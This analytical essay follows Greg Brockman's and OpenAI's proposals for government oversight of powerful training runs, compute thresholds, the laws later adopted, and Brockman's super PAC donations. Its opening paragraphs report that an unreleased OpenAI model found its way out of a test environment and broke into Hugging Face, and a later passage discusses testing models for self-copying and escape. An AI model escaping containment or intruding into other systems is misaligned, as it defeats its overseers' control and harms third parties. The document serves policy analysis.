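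Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman on why OpenAI had not used its models to check its test environment. The company had been preparing for such abilities since at least February, when it discussed a programme to give trusted defenders access to them. Brockman replied that OpenAI had begun designing a more secure environment early in the year, and that weaker models would have made much less progress in finding flaws. The second point is not very convincing, because the models OpenAI had in July were evidently good enough to find a way out of the test environment.

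The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and gave the work to other teams. The article acknowledges that the timing does not prove a connection, but OpenAI had not said who now approves such assessments or whether that person can stop a launch.

For cyber abilities, OpenAI has moved to another kind of gradual release, giving trusted defenders access first. Brockman argued that this gives defenders only a little time, because models that anyone can download are just a few months behind. Defenders should therefore use the strongest tools now to find and fix their own weaknesses. This approach is more cautious than releasing each new checkpoint to the public, and it suits a danger OpenAI already knows about, but it helps less with an ability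 nobody has thought to test.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

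If the laboratories keep improving models without releasing them, the public will fall further behind, and the next release may be the kind of large jump that Brockman wanted to avoid. Holding a model back also does not make it harmless, as Anthropic pointed out in response to the Axios report. OpenAI had not released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

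## Telling governments about powerful training runs

A government that followed only public releases would not have known this model existed until it had attacked another company. Brockman suggested a partial remedy when he asked for reports to governments on powerful training runs, tests for dangerous capabilities, and adaptable rules on large-scale computing.

Analytics India Magazine's account of the post leaves practical questions open: how large a run must be before it counts, whether the developer reports it before it starts or after it ends, and who does the testing. There also has to be a penalty for not reporting, and officials need the power to stop a run if a report alarms them. Without that power, the government only learns of the danger a little earlier than everyone else. The moratorium in the Future of Life Institute's letter would at least have settled the question of stopping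 runs.

OpenAI had made this request before. AI Impacts (2023), a research group that collected the laboratories' statements on policy, quotes a February 2023 OpenAI document that said major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". The document also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a run. In March Altman told New York magazine that he wanted "government auditors sitting in our buildings". Brockman had urged Congress in 2018 to put more resources into measuring AI progress. His 2023 post was, if anything, one of the vaguer versions of the idea.

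### What OpenAI added in May and June 2023

Altman filled several of the gaps when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have to test such models before release, with outside help, and publish the results.

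Altman went further in his spoken answers, which AI Impacts quotes. When a senator asked what he would do if he were king for a day, he said he would create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild", and independent experts would check the results. He therefore specified who would check the models and a serious penalty, and the test he suggested looks well chosen after the Hugging Face incident.

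He was less clear about stopping a run. He told the senators that a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach, and that what mattered included safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". A model can't be tested before it is trained, so he may have meant tests on the previous model or on a small trial version. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it didn't understand and would need to pause, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model, and he didn't say what would count as one.

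Six days later Brockman, Altman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They thought the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. That suggestion is closer to the pause letter than anything in Brockman's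 post.

Brockman explained the comparison at a conference that month, describing the IAEA as the kind of organisation that could "have insight into super-large training runs", according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023). The analogy works best for the hardware. A large run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something physical to look for, as they do with uranium enrichment. It works less well once a model is trained, because anyone who obtains the model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost. The IAEA also cannot punish a country itself. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

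In June OpenAI made its most specific proposal on training, in written comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency studying how to hold AI developers accountable. According to AI Impacts, the company wrote that it "could be appropriate to consider" registration for training runs likely to produce highly capable models. It also suggested that developers might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and that companies renting out computing power could help enforce this. A government could prevent a run from starting by refusing a licence, so this is the closest OpenAI came to saying who could block one.

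Anthropic made a more specific reporting proposal in its comments to the same agency. Developers would enter each large run in a confidential registry before training began, including the computing infrastructure, expected completion date and safety plans. Brockman's request would have been much easier to judge with that much detail.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

A company with billions of dollars can afford licences and audits more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers. Critics therefore accused OpenAI and other large companies of regulatory capture, meaning that the companies wanted rules to keep smaller competitors out.

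Brockman proposed limiting who the rules would cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants Frontier AI regulation* reports that he told the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that frontier models should have special oversight, but not at the expense of other models, especially open-source ones, which others can use and modify. The Decoder took this as an indirect reply to the charge. In its May statement, OpenAI had likewise proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits.

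This answer is fairly good, because under the June proposal the first company to need a licence would be whichever one was trying to go beyond the models already shown to be safe, and in 2023 that was probably OpenAI. The large companies also disagreed with one another. Google opposed a new "Department of AI" and wanted existing regulators to do the work, which would be odd if licensing simply benefited incumbents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #13*, mocked the idea that the May proposal was a profit-driven attempt to shut out competitors.

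But the exemption protects small developers only while they stay small. An open-source project that reaches the frontier would face the same rules as OpenAI, and some would hurt it more. OpenAI can restrict the use of a model on its own servers, whereas a project that has published its parameters cannot take them back. That may justify strict rules, but they would still favour companies that keep their models closed.

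The exemption also covered OpenAI's own products. Brockman said at the conference that he was not necessarily thinking of even "the GPT4s of today", and that governments should have a framework in place before anyone built the more dangerous systems. That is sensible if the threshold stays fixed, but if the companies always set it just above their current models, they can support regulation without ever being subject to it.

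### Counting the operations

OpenAI used two kinds of threshold in these proposals. Altman spoke of capabilities, while the May statement also allowed for compute. The difference matters for Brockman's request because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do until it is at least partly trained.

The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

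A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Governments have used two main thresholds for training compute, 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. Training a model with 10^12 parameters (one trillion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

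The smaller model would cross the European threshold, though, if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which would bring its compute to 1.02 × 10^25. Compute also depends on a model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its compute would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold but well below the American one.

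A regulator can check such a figure against the company's hardware. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 per second, so the larger run takes three million seconds, or about 35 days. A company using that many processors would find it hard to justify reporting no large training runs. This is presumably why OpenAI thought tracking compute and energy use could make oversight workable.

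However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the 1.2 × 10^26 run becomes a 1.2 × 10^25 run and drops below the American threshold. Another tenfold improvement takes it below the European one. OpenAI acknowledged in its statement that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, which is a problem for a plan that depends on spotting large projects.

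The formula also doesn't account for distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs, because it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the subject of the White House's complaint about distillation, came close to the best American systems, Forlini reports. The formula covers only training, so it also leaves out what a finished model gains from tools or more time to work on each problem.

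A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. If the compute used to train leading systems keeps doubling every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that only leading systems reach this year will therefore cover many ordinary models a few years later, unless someone raises it.

Even so, compute is a reasonable basis for deciding who has to report, as long as what happens next depends on tests for dangerous capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), published a month after Brockman's post, recommends using such tests to decide whether and how to continue training a model that shows early signs of risk, and whether to deploy it. Brockman's post asked for both reports and tests but did not connect them in this way.

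### The rules governments adopted

The United States came close to adopting Brockman's reporting request. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which partly addresses the problem that a small specialised model can be dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and size.

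The order probably would not have applied to GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, a fifth of the threshold. That fits Brockman's view that governments should prepare for later systems. The order required companies to report but not to get permission, so a company could disclose a worrying test result and continue training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the closest match to Brockman's request lasted less than 15 months.

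The federal government has intervened since then. According to Forlini, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns, and Brockman said OpenAI had to work "very closely" with officials before it released GPT-5.6. This is more power over releases than Biden's order provided. It is also less predictable than a published threshold, which would let companies know in advance when they have to involve the government.

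The European Union's AI Act is still in force and has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it, which gives the law some of the flexibility Brockman wanted.

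These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, its powers mainly concern what reaches the European market. The Act gives it no clear authority to halt a training run and generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale.

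California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely addresses the worry about small competitors. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

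SB 53 does not require companies to announce training runs, but it partly addresses unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Such a summary would have provided useful information about the kind of model OpenAI was testing in July.

### Leading the Future

Brockman has since become a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against laws like California's. He and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes its aim as light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

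Critics give a less favourable description. At the launch, Moore (2025) wrote in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the group aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. Stan (2026) described AI super PACs in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

Some of the critics worked for OpenAI. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees saw the gift as the company's leadership trying to block regulation. Brockman replied that he had donated in a personal capacity and did not agree with all of the group's spending. In June 2026 he told staff he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, although the group had announced a second $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back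 down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from staff.

The group's most revealing race was a Democratic primary in New York that month, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so if the group meant to show politicians that supporting AI rules would end their careers, the result was poor evidence for it.

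Leading the Future did worse in November. Stan reports that committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina, the group spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she lost the general election to the incumbent Democrat. The group put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a win proves little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the vote that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

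The losses are weak evidence about what voters think of AI regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races also lost. Opposition to data centers, a separate issue from reporting training runs, also hurt the industry. But the group did not get the friendly Congress it had spent money to elect, and it had just over $20 million left.

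Whether any of this contradicts the 2023 request depends partly on what a national rulebook would contain. Brockman had asked for oversight of a few very powerful models, and in May 2023 he and his co-authors wanted countries and eventually an international body to provide it, but he never asked for fifty states to write their own rules. A company that trains one model for the whole country has good reason to want one set of tests, and reporting a training run is among the lightest forms of regulation. Brockman also still expresses support for AI safety. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) notes that he signed an AI safety accord this autumn. *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, reports that the signatories promised President Trump that they would accept independent audits and keep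 their AI from getting into other systems unexpectedly.

The case against him is that when he gave the money, Trump had already revoked the federal reporting rule, so state laws were the main American requirements left for frontier developers. Overriding them before Congress had passed a replacement would have left less oversight than Brockman asked for in 2023. The RAISE Act is also aimed at the largest developers, which he had said governments should watch, so he can't easily defend the campaign against Bores as protecting small developers or open source. Forlini reports that he gave another $25 million to a super PAC aligned with Trump in January 2026. The audits he promised this autumn bind only the companies that signed, while in 2023 he wanted governments to require testing.

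The second case seems stronger. A person can consistently want national rules and oppose state ones, but Brockman funded a group that fought the existing rules much harder than it promoted a national duty to report training runs. He could remove most of the doubt by publicly backing a federal bill with a compute threshold, mandatory tests and a regulator able to stop a run.
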